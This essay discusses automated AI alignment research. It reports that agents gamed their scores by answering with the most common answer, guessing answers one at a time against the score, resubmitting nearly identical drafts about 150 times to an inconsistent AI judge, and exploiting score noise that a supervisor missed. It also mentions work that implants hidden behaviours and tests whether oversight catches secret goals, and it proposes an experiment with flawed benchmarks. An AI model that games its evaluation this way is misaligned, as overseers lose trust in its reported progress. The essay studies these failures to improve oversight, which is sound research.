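The earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows more of this behaviour. It examines how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and that student would reach 80%, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75.

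In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which of two chat replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suspect that their crude way of extracting the model's preferences was partly to blame.

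Human direction did help in this study. Agents that were each given a different, deliberately vague starting point progressed faster and had better final results than agents given none, which quickly settled on similar ideas. In early trials, giving agents very specific ideas made results worse. Chen and colleagues' agents used a newer model and could draw on a literature survey, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict, but the difference between their results is a reason not to generalise from either.

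The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one ignored the weak teacher and gave the most common answer to each question, which was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others discovered correct answers by changing one guess at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found another. Some of the tricks worked on test questions chosen to differ from the training ones, because those questions had the same weakness.

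These hacks support the optimists' case, but they are also a warning. Within days, the researchers learned something from each hack about their target that they hadn't known when they designed it. They responded by using only the chat task for the search and reserving mathematics and code for testing finished methods. But they learned these things by looking at how the agents had got their scores, and the scores alone would have looked like progress.

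*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes two runs where the scoring was plainly inadequate. In one, agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then designed harder tests for themselves and eventually produced a useful result. When the group repeated the run, the new agents did much the same.

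In the other run, an AI judge scored a blog post that the agents were supposed to improve by gathering evidence. They worked out that the judge was inconsistent and resubmitted nearly identical drafts about 150 times. The researchers asked them to try something new, changed the scoring, and finally gave them a better draft written by a person. The agents submitted the person's draft, saw that it scored poorly, and went back to resubmitting their own. (The task also told them in advance what to conclude, which may have encouraged this.)

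The agents in these two runs may have differed less than it seems. Those in the first run had nothing left to gain from the official score, while those in the second could always try for a higher one and had originally been instructed to maximise it. Telling agents what the score is for may not be enough to stop them from chasing a higher one. A reader commenting on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* had told Claude that a hidden test was the true goal, but Claude's last 13 submissions still differed only in their random seeds.

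Supervisors can miss these things too. In a third Arcadia run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had done valuable work, but one had spent more than ten submissions exploiting noise in the score.

### The missing experiment

Neither Anthropic study measured how long people or agents keep using a wrong target before they reject it. Researchers could measure this by giving agents an alignment benchmark with a subtle flaw and timing how long the agents, and the people supervising them, take to reject the benchmark.

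For example, they could build a sycophancy benchmark in which the user is wrong in every question. Each answer would be marked correctly, so a person who checked 25 examples for marking errors would find none. But a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score. A second, hidden test, in which the user is right half the time, would show how much harm the training was doing. The agents would need to see some of the examples, which Chen and colleagues' agents did not, since they could hardly be expected to notice the pattern otherwise. They would also need a legitimate way to report that a benchmark is unsound.

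The researchers should record separately when an agent first notes in its reasoning that the benchmark is flawed, when it tells somebody, and when it stops trying to raise the score. The agent that compared its reruns to a lottery did only the first. Some benchmarks should be sound, and the supervisors should not know which are flawed. Otherwise, an agent that objected to every benchmark would look like the best researcher.

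The test of speed would use one agent in some runs and five in others. Suppose one agent proposes 0.6 methods an hour and five propose three. If people take ten hours to reject the benchmark in both cases, the single agent will have built six methods on it and the team 30, for an amplification ratio of 5. If the team's results look strange enough that people notice the flaw and reject the benchmark within two hours, the team will also have built only six methods, and the ratio will be 1.

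Arcadia Impact plans a related test of whether people can notice that an agent has the wrong goal. It will secretly give agents a research objective of their own and see whether its oversight catches them. The experiment with flawed benchmarks would instead test whether anyone notices that the people themselves have the wrong goal.

The experiment would not be expensive. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost $960 for 48 hours, so twenty runs would cost about $19,000, plus computing and the supervisors' time. Finding realistic flaws would be harder. The researchers could use benchmarks that people once trusted and later abandoned, provided the agents hadn't read about the benchmarks' flaws, rather than plant flaws themselves. The researchers could also use any candidates that Chen and colleagues at first thought were good but rejected after inspection.
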